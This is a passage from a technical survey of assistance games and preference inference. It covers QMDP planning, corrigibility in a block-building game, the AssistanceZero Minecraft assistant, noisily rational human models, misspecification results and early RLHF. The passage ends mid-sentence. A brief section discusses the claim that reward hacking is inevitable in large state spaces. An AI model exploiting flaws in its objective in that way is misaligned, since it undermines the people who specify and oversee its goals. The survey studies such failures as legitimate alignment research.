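The proof that cost must also grow with the number of states covers fewer methods. It applies when each bit of a message can shift beliefs by only a limited factor and the parties first build a common prior by a particular procedure. Two priors over D states can differ in D − 1 independent numbers, and such a method may have to reconcile all of them. Other methods might avoid this cost.

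For parties with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound grows exponentially with D. Even for two parties with a common prior, one task and a tolerance of 1/2, the bound is about 10 to the power of 10¹³ basic operations. This is an upper limit for one method, so agreement may take fewer. A separate lower bound applies to methods in which the parties estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. If two priors differ only on a one-in-a-million event, the parties can need about a million samples to notice the difference.

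Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective, is inevitable in large state spaces. The lower bound supports the weaker claim that such methods will miss some rare disagreements. Whether a system exploits them depends on its goals and which states it can reach.

Reaching agreement in this sense is a different problem from inferring preferences. In Nayebi's model, any party can score a given state, but the parties disagree about which state they are in. The cook and the assistant might both know that spoiled stock makes bad soup but disagree about whether this stock is spoiled. Either may revise their view towards the other's, and they can end up agreeing on a wrong answer. In preference inference, θ belongs to the cook, so only the assistant has to change its mind. A cook who could list 300 yes-or-no preferences could identify one combination out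 of 2³⁰⁰ by sending only 300 bits. Cooks usually can't recite such a list, so the assistant has to infer it from what they take out of the cupboard.

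## Shortcuts in planning for an uncertain goal

Exact planning takes a lot of computation, mainly because the assistant has to work out everything it might learn later. It can avoid most of that work by planning as though there will soon be nothing left to learn. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this shortcut, called QMDP. Engineers still use it, and *Vec-QMDP* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars that must plan in real time.

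### Assuming the answer comes free

QMDP finds the best plan for each goal as if that goal were known, then averages the results using the assistant's current beliefs:

QMDP score of an action = Σ P(θ) × (value of taking the action, then acting as well as possible for a known θ)

With ten recipes, the assistant solves ten ordinary planning problems in which nothing is hidden. Then, for each action, it multiplies the value under each recipe by that recipe's probability and adds up the results. It never considers what the cook might do next or how its own beliefs would change. Like the modified Bellman update, this method still needs a separate calculation for every θ.

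The kitchen example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the two lunches are equally likely, the payoffs are as before, and asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.1. The assistant can also wait without any penalty, but the cook is reading and will reveal nothing unless asked.

| Action | QMDP score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch the ham | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heat the stock | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
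| Wait | 1 | 0.9, if the assistant asks afterwards |

The assistant waits, because the formula assumes that it will know the goal one step later whatever it does. After that step, its beliefs and the scores are unchanged, so it waits again instead of asking. A penalty for delay does not help, because asking takes a step too. If waiting is impossible, the assistant does ask, but a question about the weather would score as well as a question about lunch.

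Milos Hauskrecht proved in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011, first published in 2000) that QMDP never underestimates the value of a situation. Here its estimate is 1 and the true value is 0.9. Planning over beliefs would remove this error, but solving the ten separate plans more accurately would not.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) overstates this flaw in one of its two examples. In that example, the tiger problem, an agent can open one of two doors or listen, for a penalty of 1, to learn which of them hides a tiger. Opening the safe door is worth 100 and opening the other is worth nothing. The paper concludes that a QMDP planner would never listen, but the formula gives listening a score of 99 and opening either door a score of 50, so the planner would listen unless it could also pause without penalty,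 which would score 100. The other example does show the flaw. A drone looking for a car on a grid of nine squares can climb to see them all, for a penalty of 2, or fly to the next square, for a penalty of 1. Since the formula assumes that any move will reveal the car, the drone sets off in an arbitrary direction.

The flaw matters much less when information arrives anyway. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) used QMDP in a robot arm that people steer with a joystick, for example to pick up a bite of food with a fork. An earlier paper on the method, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), accepts that the system "never tries to gather information", on the grounds that the person is always moving the joystick. QMDP also has the advantage that the robot will never work against the person's movements just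 to see how they react.

The usual alternative was to predict one goal with high confidence and then help with it. In the feeding task, a robot that did this took 29.4 seconds on average to predict the goal confidently enough, and it helped for only 31% of the time. The QMDP robot could turn the fork and move it towards all the bites at once before it had identified the one the person wanted. People finished sooner with it and used the joystick less. They preferred it for feeding, though Javdani and colleagues found no significant difference in preference in a simpler grasping task.

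### Averaging over goals or betting on one

An assistant could save more work by drawing one goal at random, according to its beliefs, and following the plan for that goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compares this with QMDP. In the first set of problems, a simulated person wants one of four gems behind locked doors and gives one instruction, such as asking for the red key when there are three red keys. In the second, the person is setting a table or preparing food, with 6 to 12 possible goals. The assistant infers the goal from the person's movements and words by inverse planning, using a language model to estimate how likely someone with a given plan is to say those words.

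The table shows how each method did with the same beliefs. Precision is the share of the assistant's choices that were among the best ways to help, and recall is the share of the best ways to help that it chose.

| Problems | Method | Precision | Recall | Relative plan length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gems | Averaging (QMDP) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gems | Sampling one goal | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
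| Household | Averaging (QMDP) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household | Sampling one goal | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.22 |

Averaging is safer when one action suits several goals. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The first is the quickest way to the blue gem, which is the most likely goal, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. The second door leads to both gems. Averaging chose the second door, while sampling opened the first 66% of the time.

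To see why, suppose a person wants the blue gem with probability 2/3 and the green gem with probability 1/3. The first door is worth 1 to someone who wants blue and 0 to someone who wants green, and the second is worth 0.9 to either. A planner that averages over the goals scores the doors at 0.67 and 0.9 and opens the second. A planner that samples one goal opens the first door two times out of three, so its expected value is only 0.74. It considers only the goal it sampled, so it opens a door that is good for both goals only when that door is also the best for the sampled one.

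Sampling did better than averaging in the one gem problem where the inference was wrong. The person had acted inefficiently, and the assistant became confident of the wrong gem. Averaging then consistently gave the wrong help, while sampling sometimes picked the true goal by luck. Suppose two goals need different help, and the assistant wrongly gives the true one a probability of 0.1. It will help one time in ten by sampling and never by averaging. But if the assistant's beliefs are accurate, sampling is right less often than averaging, as with the guest who imagines only one lunch.

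Watching the person for longer corrected more errors than randomizing did. In the main comparison, the assistant stopped updating its beliefs once it began to help. When Tan and colleagues let it continue, the precision of averaging in the gem problems rose from 0.97 to 1.00. For a version that used only the person's movements and not their words, precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88. This supports the argument for QMDP in robot arms, because the assistant learned what it needed from the person's next moves without making any effort to learn. Tan and colleagues still regard the assistant's failure to ask questions as a weakness when uncertainty is high, and suggest planning over beliefs to correct it.

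### A ceiling on what one action can convey

Evidence the assistant gets without seeking it helps only if the assistant infers enough from it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns, each adding one block to a stack of two. The goal is either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong block loses them 1.

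The robot interprets the person's move as standard inverse reinforcement learning would, as the choice of someone building alone. Someone who wants the low shape must put the block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can add the two blocks in either order, so they choose the side half the time. If b is the prior probability of the low shape, then after seeing a block at the side the robot believes in the low shape with probability

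b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, that probability is 0.4. The robot adds the second side block only if the probability is above 0.5, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The person therefore cannot get the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person cannot correct it in time. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3.

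These figures already assume that the person never makes a mistake. Allowing for mistakes makes the side block weaker evidence, so the belief falls below 0.4. A second observation of the same strength would raise it from 0.4 to 0.57, but by then the structure is finished. The general result covers any action that is optimal under more than one goal. Suppose k actions are optimal for the true goal and m for its only rival, and the person takes an action that is optimal for both. The belief in the true goal then cannot exceed

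m × b ÷ (m × b + k × (1 − b))

The ceiling is higher when the rival goal allows many other actions. With k = 1, m = 10 and b = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.77. If the same actions are optimal for both goals, the robot learns nothing.

More computation would not change the robot's answer, because it has already applied Bayes' rule exactly. The answer is correct if people build as though they were alone, since only 40% of those who put the block at the side would then want the low shape. But it is wrong if people choose their moves with the robot's reaction in mind.

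### Reading actions as signals

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the ceiling by having the robot reason about a person who anticipates its reaction:

1. The robot first imagines a naive robot that reads the person as acting alone. This naive robot usually, but not always, takes the action it rates highest.
2. It works out which move a person would make if they expected that response.
3. It then interprets the real person's move as though such a person had made it.

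With b at 0.25 and moderate noise (β = 1), the naive robot follows a side block with another side block 40% of the time, but follows a top block with another top block only 12% of the time. Someone who wants the tall shape therefore expects a score of 1.76 from starting on top and 1.20 from starting at the side, so they start on top. Someone who wants the low shape expects 0.80 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so they start at the side. Because the two goals now lead to different first moves, a side block raises the robot's belief in the low shape to 1 for any prior above zero, if people reliably choose the better move.

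The signal depends on the noise in the first step. A naive robot that always took its highest-rated action would complete the tall shape after either move, so a person who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer the top.

One-step planning is exact for what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, every goal has a signal that is not the best move for any other goal, and sending it still lets the pair earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. QMDP's assumption that uncertainty vanishes after one step is therefore true in these games. Once the plans for known goals are available, their algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

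This is a narrow class. No two goals can share a signal, so the person needs at least as many possible moves as there are goals. A cook with four moves and ten recipes does not meet this requirement. The paperclip example from the original work on assistance games also falls outside the class, because the person gives up 0.04 to send the signal.

The larger worry is that people may not be signalling. Tan and colleagues, citing work by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan from 2020, warn that solutions to assistance games may assume that people act more strategically than they do. In the block example with b at 0.25, the robot that reads people literally always builds the tall shape and is right 75% of the time. The robot that expects signals is always right if everyone signals. If nobody does, half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side by chance and get the low one, so the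 robot is right 62.5% of the time. Expecting signals works better than reading people literally if more than a third of the people who want the tall shape are signalling.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong. That is true in this example, since anyone who learns how the robot reacts can get either shape. But it benefits only people who have learned this, and the pilot study by Malik and colleagues suggests that many people may not adapt to such a robot. The test was also a calculation with two goals and no human participants.

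### Learning to plan in Minecraft

These methods all need a list of goals short enough to go through one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues could not make such a list for their Minecraft assistant, which helps build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant also has many actions to choose from, because it can place or break blocks anywhere in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each correct change earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

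Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts an assistant's behaviour by trial and error. The assistant's early guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. They believe PPO failed because the assistant had to learn what the person wanted while also learning how to help, using one noisy score that also depended on the person's actions.

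Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house. A tree search then uses these outputs to try out possible futures:

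1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that the network suggests or that did well in earlier simulations.
2. It draws the person's next action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blocks.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not seen before, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward.

After each batch of games, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the actual houses and what the person did.

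The predictions consist of 11,000 numbers, one for each of ten block types at 1,100 locations, instead of one for each possible house, so they cannot represent a belief such as "the walls are either all stone or all wood". This does no harm when calculating the reward of a single action, because the points depend only on whether each block is right. The network can also revise its predictions for all the other walls when the person places a stone block. The approximation would do more harm in a task like the salad bar, where the value of one ingredient depends on the others.

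The table shows results from 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The builder in these games was a program that imitated human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
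| AssistanceZero, no search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that the search matters only in training. By the time the assistant works with a builder, its network has already learned what the search found, so the method is amortised inference applied to planning. In a smaller test, an assistant whose network had no memory of earlier moves contributed nothing, which is expected if the assistant helps by inferring the goal from the builder's past actions.

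Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a network trained to imitate an expert human assistant, and with the human expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining misplaced blocks itself after they broke one or two.

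### What this means for intractability

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games are a tractable way to train assistants for complex environments. This is compatible with the hardness theorems, which rule out a fast method that is optimal on every input. AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to be optimal, and the expert's higher rating suggests that better help was possible. It also works only on the assistant's half of the game, since it looks for the best response to a fixed model of the person. The experiment does show that helping can be feasible even when the number of possible goals is enormous. Houses have regular structures that a network can learn, and each of the builder's moves reveals something about the rest of the house.

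Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who play many rounds. Their efficient algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would have earned. They prove that guaranteeing a larger share is intractable.

AssistanceZero can also undervalue information, though for a different reason from QMDP. Its search simulates how the person's actions will change its predictions, much like an older tree search called POMCP. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that such planners would value information correctly if they had unlimited time, but tend to neglect it when time is limited, because gathering information leads to a reward only if the search also happens to try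 the right actions afterwards. More search should therefore reduce the error. The Minecraft experiments do not test this, since the assistant couldn't ask questions and the builder kept providing evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues propose similar training for chatbots, which currently have little incentive to ask questions.

The results depend heavily on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models and trained an assistant with each. Two of the models chose actions to maximize reward, one with some randomness, which approximates the noisily rational model. These two predicted real players' actions far worse than the other six and built much too fast, completing 96% and 97% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. The assistants trained with these two models did worst when paired with the other models.

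The model chosen for the human study combines imitation with search and completes 44% of a house in five minutes. Its imitation part learned from only 18 games by five people. The assistant still helped 16 other people, so the model did not have to be perfect, but they were all building houses under the same rules. If a player's habits differ from those in the recordings, the assistant may misread their moves. Recordings of a wider range of players might correct that, but more search during training would not, because the search uses predictions from the same model.

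## Treating people as noisily rational

The assistants that helped least in the Minecraft study had trained with simulated builders who chose whatever earned the most reward. Most systems that infer preferences still assume something similar about people. An exact model of a cook would include how far ahead they plan, what they forget and which foods they find hard to resist, but nobody has such a model of even one person. The noisily rational formula replaces all of that with a single number, β, and treats any departure from the cook's best action as random.

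### What the formula saves

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the formula to each action separately. The likelihood of everything the person did is then a product with one factor for each step:

P(actions | R) = product over steps of [exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))]

R is a candidate reward function, and the sum covers every action b available in situation s. Q(s, a) is the value of action a in that situation, including later rewards. PolicyWalk, the original sampling program, approximates the posterior by moving step by step among reward functions, visiting the probable ones most often. It has to keep updating its plan as the rewards change. The faster sampler by Bajgar and colleagues avoids this replanning by proposing the values Q first, then calculating the reward for each action as its value minus the discounted value of the best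 next action. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses both samplers.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the formula to whole paths, so that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Suppose a driver can reach the airport by three equally good routes. At the first junction, a left turn leads to one of them, and a right turn leads to a fork between the other two. Applying the formula to each turn gives the left-hand route a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, while applying it to whole routes gives each a probability of 1/3.

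The maximum-entropy method also returns a single set of weights instead of a posterior. It adjusts the weight on motorways, for example, until the formula predicts as many miles of motorway driving as the drivers actually drove. When actions have predictable effects, the search cannot get stuck on a second-best answer, because there is no local optimum other than the best one. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), used data from more than 25 taxi drivers and over 100,000 miles of driving. In tests of the maximum-entropy method on road data, its most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route by 79% on average, compared with 77% for the formula applied turn by turn and 72% for a rule based on expected travel time.

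Neither method requires the observer to model how a particular person thinks. The observer needs only the best plan for each reward function, which standard algorithms can compute in small problems. Because every action has a nonzero probability, a single mistake never rules out the correct reward.

### Temptation read as desire

A method can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who predicts that this person will keep smoking will be correct, but may wrongly conclude that the person values smoking.

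Psychologists often describe temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per hour, and a cook values biscuits at 6 and soup, which takes an hour to make, at 10. Ten hours before dinner each day, the biscuits are worth 6 ÷ 11 = 0.55 and the soup 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83, so the cook plans to have soup. At dinner time, the biscuits are worth 6 and the soup only 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so the cook eats the biscuits instead.

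An assistant that expects the cook to choose the preferred food with probability 0.8 multiplies the odds that biscuits are the favourite by 4 each evening the cook chooses them. If it starts with even odds, they reach 4 to 1 after one evening and 16,384 to 1 after a week. The assistant becomes more confident in the wrong answer with each observation, and it will keep stocking biscuits.

Random errors have the opposite effect. Suppose another cook also prefers soup but takes biscuits by mistake one evening in five. In a typical ten evenings, this cook has soup eight times and biscuits twice. The two mistakes cancel out two of the soups, and the remaining six put the odds that the cook prefers soup at 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. An assistant that assumed a mistake only one time in twenty would reach about 47 million to 1, and one that assumed two in five would reach about 11 to 1. A wrong β makes the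 assistant overconfident or underconfident, but the assistant still picks the right food.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

An obvious remedy is to infer how the cook plans along with what the cook wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. The nightly biscuits therefore have many explanations:

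- The cook wants biscuits and plans well.
- The cook wants soup and gives in to temptation.
- The cook wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The cook hates biscuits and always does whatever is worst by the cook's own standards.

The last two are absurd, but a preference for simple explanations is not enough to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a program contains a planner and a reward function, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The behaviour is the same and the program is only a few characters longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a set of wants from its exact opposite.

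It may even favour the absurd explanations. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that lists what the cook does. The explanation that the cook wants to do exactly what the cook does is barely longer than that list. An explanation that people would accept needs more detail, which might include why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that acceptable explanations are therefore longer than the absurd ones, but they do not prove it. The result about reversed preferences does not depend on this argument.

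More computation would not help. In the hardness results for Bayesian networks, the evidence determines the answer, but calculating it is difficult. Here, the observer already knows what the cook would do in every situation, so watching longer would teach it nothing. The explanations fit equally well even though the observer can also compare the lengths of shortest programs, which no real computer can do in general. Whatever an assistant then does to help, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

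The theorem still applies if we ask the cook, because the answer is also behaviour. Treating it as honest and well informed assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. Noisy rationality is also a normative assumption, and it excludes the tempted cook as well as the reversed and indifferent ones.

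### How far a small error spreads

No model of people will ever be free of error, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so designers need to know whether a mostly accurate model yields mostly accurate preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this for an observer with unlimited data. An observer who uses the noisily rational formula will learn which behaviour is best for the person if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities. The cook who makes random mistakes meets this condition, but the tempted cook does not. Learning how the person would rank every way of behaving is harder, because the person must then follow the formula exactly, although the observer can be wrong about β. If the observer instead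 assumes that people always choose perfectly, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about their preferences.

These guarantees require the observer to know how much the person discounts the future and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an arbitrarily small mistake about either can produce an error of about 0.5. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. In 2022 they had presumed that a small mistake would do little harm.

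The reason is that some rewards cancel out and have no effect on behaviour. Suppose the cook values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's. If washing up tonight has a reward of −9 and a clean kitchen tomorrow has a reward of 10, the two cancel and the cook is indifferent. The cook would also be indifferent if the rewards were −9,000 and 10,000. With a discount factor of 0.91, washing up would have a net value of 0.1 in the first case and 100 in the second. An assistant that assumes 0.91 sees the same behaviour in both cases and has to draw the same conclusion, so it must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

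Skalse and Abate also proved that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred ranking. This is less alarming than it sounds because the reversed preference can be very weak. A cook who hardly cares what is for lunch chooses almost at random, so a tiny change in how often they choose each dish can reverse the apparent preference. The distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts this as a very large error, although the wrong lunch would hardly bother the cook. The washing-up example is more serious because the rewards that cancel out can be large.

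In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. One source of this sensitivity is that the formula calculates rewards from the logarithms of choice frequencies, which makes rare actions influential. With β at 1, a cook who chooses soup over a sandwich 99% of the time seems to value the soup 4.6 units more. At 99.9%, the difference rises to 6.9 units.

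Encouragingly, Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The main condition, strong log-concavity, means roughly that one reward function fits the data best and that the fit worsens steeply in every direction away from it. They tested their theory in grid mazes and in the video game Lunar Lander, using simulated players and ten real people.

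Skalse and Abate object that many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, so there is no single best one, and that nobody has shown that the condition typically holds. They also criticize the measure of error, which compares the numbers in two reward functions directly. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for soup are very close by that measure, but they lead to opposite choices about whether to eat it. The favourable bound is therefore useful to a designer who can check the condition for a particular task and set of reward functions, but it does not guarantee in general that better models of people will give better inferences.

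### Modelling a particular bias

Designers who know about a bias can build it into the likelihood. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation, using a walker who can eat at a vegetarian café or at one of two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker heads for the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. The first seems to have abandoned a plan, and the second seems to have expected to be tempted. Their program accounts for the walker's preferences, impatience and random errors together, and can also allow for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open.

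In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and reached the café by the long route on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, while a version without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café. They take this as agreement with their program, but guessing could easily produce 27 out of 50. Another experiment gives them better support. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. These people rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the new route.

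Such a program needs to see more than the final choice. If the assistant only watches the cook eat biscuits at dinner time, impatience and a love of biscuits explain the evidence equally well. A shopping list full of vegetables, written that morning, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Modelling false beliefs can help in the same way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who evaluates pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one. A system that took the evaluation at face value might conclude that the person does not mind the flaw. If the system knows what the person believed about each piece, it can sometimes recover the person's real standards by treating the evaluation as a judgment of code the person thought was safe. The proof requires knowledge of those beliefs, which a real system would have to obtain.

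### When mistakes are informative

The assistant can learn more from a person with a bias it understands than from a perfectly rational person. Suppose one cook likes soup slightly more than a sandwich and another likes it far more. If both are perfectly rational, they always choose soup, and the assistant cannot tell them apart. If both are noisily rational with the same known β, the cook with the weaker preference will choose the sandwich more often. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some cases like this the rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while the noisy person's choice probabilities identify it completely.

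They also simulated drivers with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead did the same, except that those who cared a great deal about speed left the road to overtake. An observer with the correct model gave the true reward function a geometric average probability of about 0.50 after watching a short-sighted driver, but only 0.25, the same as chance, after watching a far-sighted one.

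Chan and colleagues tested several kinds of irrationality in 20 small, randomly generated planning problems with 64 possible reward functions. At its most favourable strength, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses was more informative than rational choice. Many other strengths made inference harder.

The benefit disappears if the assistant has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it could end up giving the truth less probability than its prior did, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one maze, a walker who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to consider. The observer concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. This error has a predictable direction, since the observer will underestimate how much the person values anything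 beyond their planning horizon.

Chan and colleagues found that knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than the noisily rational formula. Even the wrong model of short-sightedness helped. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a slight mistake about discounting can be disastrous, because the theorem is about the worst case among all possible reward functions. The simulations used short lists of reward functions, which might not include pairs like the two washing-up cases. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one remains on the list.

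All of Chan and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated people, because researchers can measure the error in an inferred preference only if they know the real one. With real people, they would have to infer the real preference too. This problem applies to the whole field.

### Learning biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so researchers have also tried to learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, by predicting what they do given a maze and a reward function. They then fixed the network and adjusted the reward function to find the one that best explains the behaviour in a new maze.

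Shah and colleagues avoided the Armstrong–Mindermann theorem by adding an assumption. In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 mazes in which the reward was known. In another, it first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its planning and its reward estimates together. Some of the simulated people were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, and each type was simulated with and without random errors. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function. Each of the first two columns of figures averages Shah and colleagues' results over six types of person.

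| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes perfect choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, starts near perfect choice and adjusts | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choice | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

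Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model. Shah and colleagues still conclude that the inaccuracy of the network's planning outweighs the benefit of learning, because an exact planner earned 98% with perfectly rational people and the networks that learned earned about 87%. The full results support this conclusion only for people who make no random errors. For people who do, learning was far better because the exact planner had the wrong model of them. A better planner would reduce the network's approximation error but would not fix a wrong model of people.

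When Shah and colleagues removed the near-perfect starting point and supplied no known rewards, acting on the inferred reward functions earned 3% or less of the maximum reward. Yet one of these versions correctly predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves in altered mazes, more than any other method. As the theorem allows, it had learned to predict people's actions without learning what they wanted.

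*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also argues for learning from cases with known rewards, because methods that use behaviour alone depend on strong assumptions and can fail badly when these are slightly wrong. Rewards can be treated as known when people's aims are not in doubt. For example, researchers have estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle, so they count a crash as evidence of poor driving rather than of a wish to crash. But the method works only if people plan in the same way in the new cases. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. An assistant that learned how a cook plans by watching the cook follow recipes could still misinterpret the cook's behaviour with the biscuits.

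## Fitting one reward function to human comparisons

Most chat assistants learn what people want from raters' choices between two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is usually a large neural network, and nobody can compute an exact posterior over all the settings of its weights. Developers instead keep the one setting that best fits the raters' choices.

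### From comparisons to scores

The standard formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the noisily rational model with only two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. A gap of 1.39 between the scores gives a probability of 0.8, as in the kitchen example. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. To fit the scores, a program minimises a loss:

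loss = −Σ log P(the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one)

If the model gives A a probability of 0.8, the comparison adds 0.22 to the loss when the rater chooses A and 1.61 when the rater chooses B.

Suppose raters prefer a soup recipe to a sandwich recipe in 8 comparisons out of 10. The loss is lowest when the reward gap between the recipes is log 4, or about 1.39. The same gap fits best if they prefer the soup in 800 comparisons out of 1,000. But a rough 95% range for the gap is −0.2 to 2.9 with ten comparisons and 1.2 to 1.5 with a thousand. Keeping only the best fit discards this difference in uncertainty, which the full posterior would preserve.

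A real reward model uses the same weights for every request, so the discarded uncertainty is harder to see. Many settings of the weights may fit the comparisons almost equally well but give different scores to answers unlike any the raters saw. Banghua Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on the best fit can fail where training on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds (cited in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*).

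Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. RLHF usually maximises the score minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/τ) and rescales. Solving for r gives

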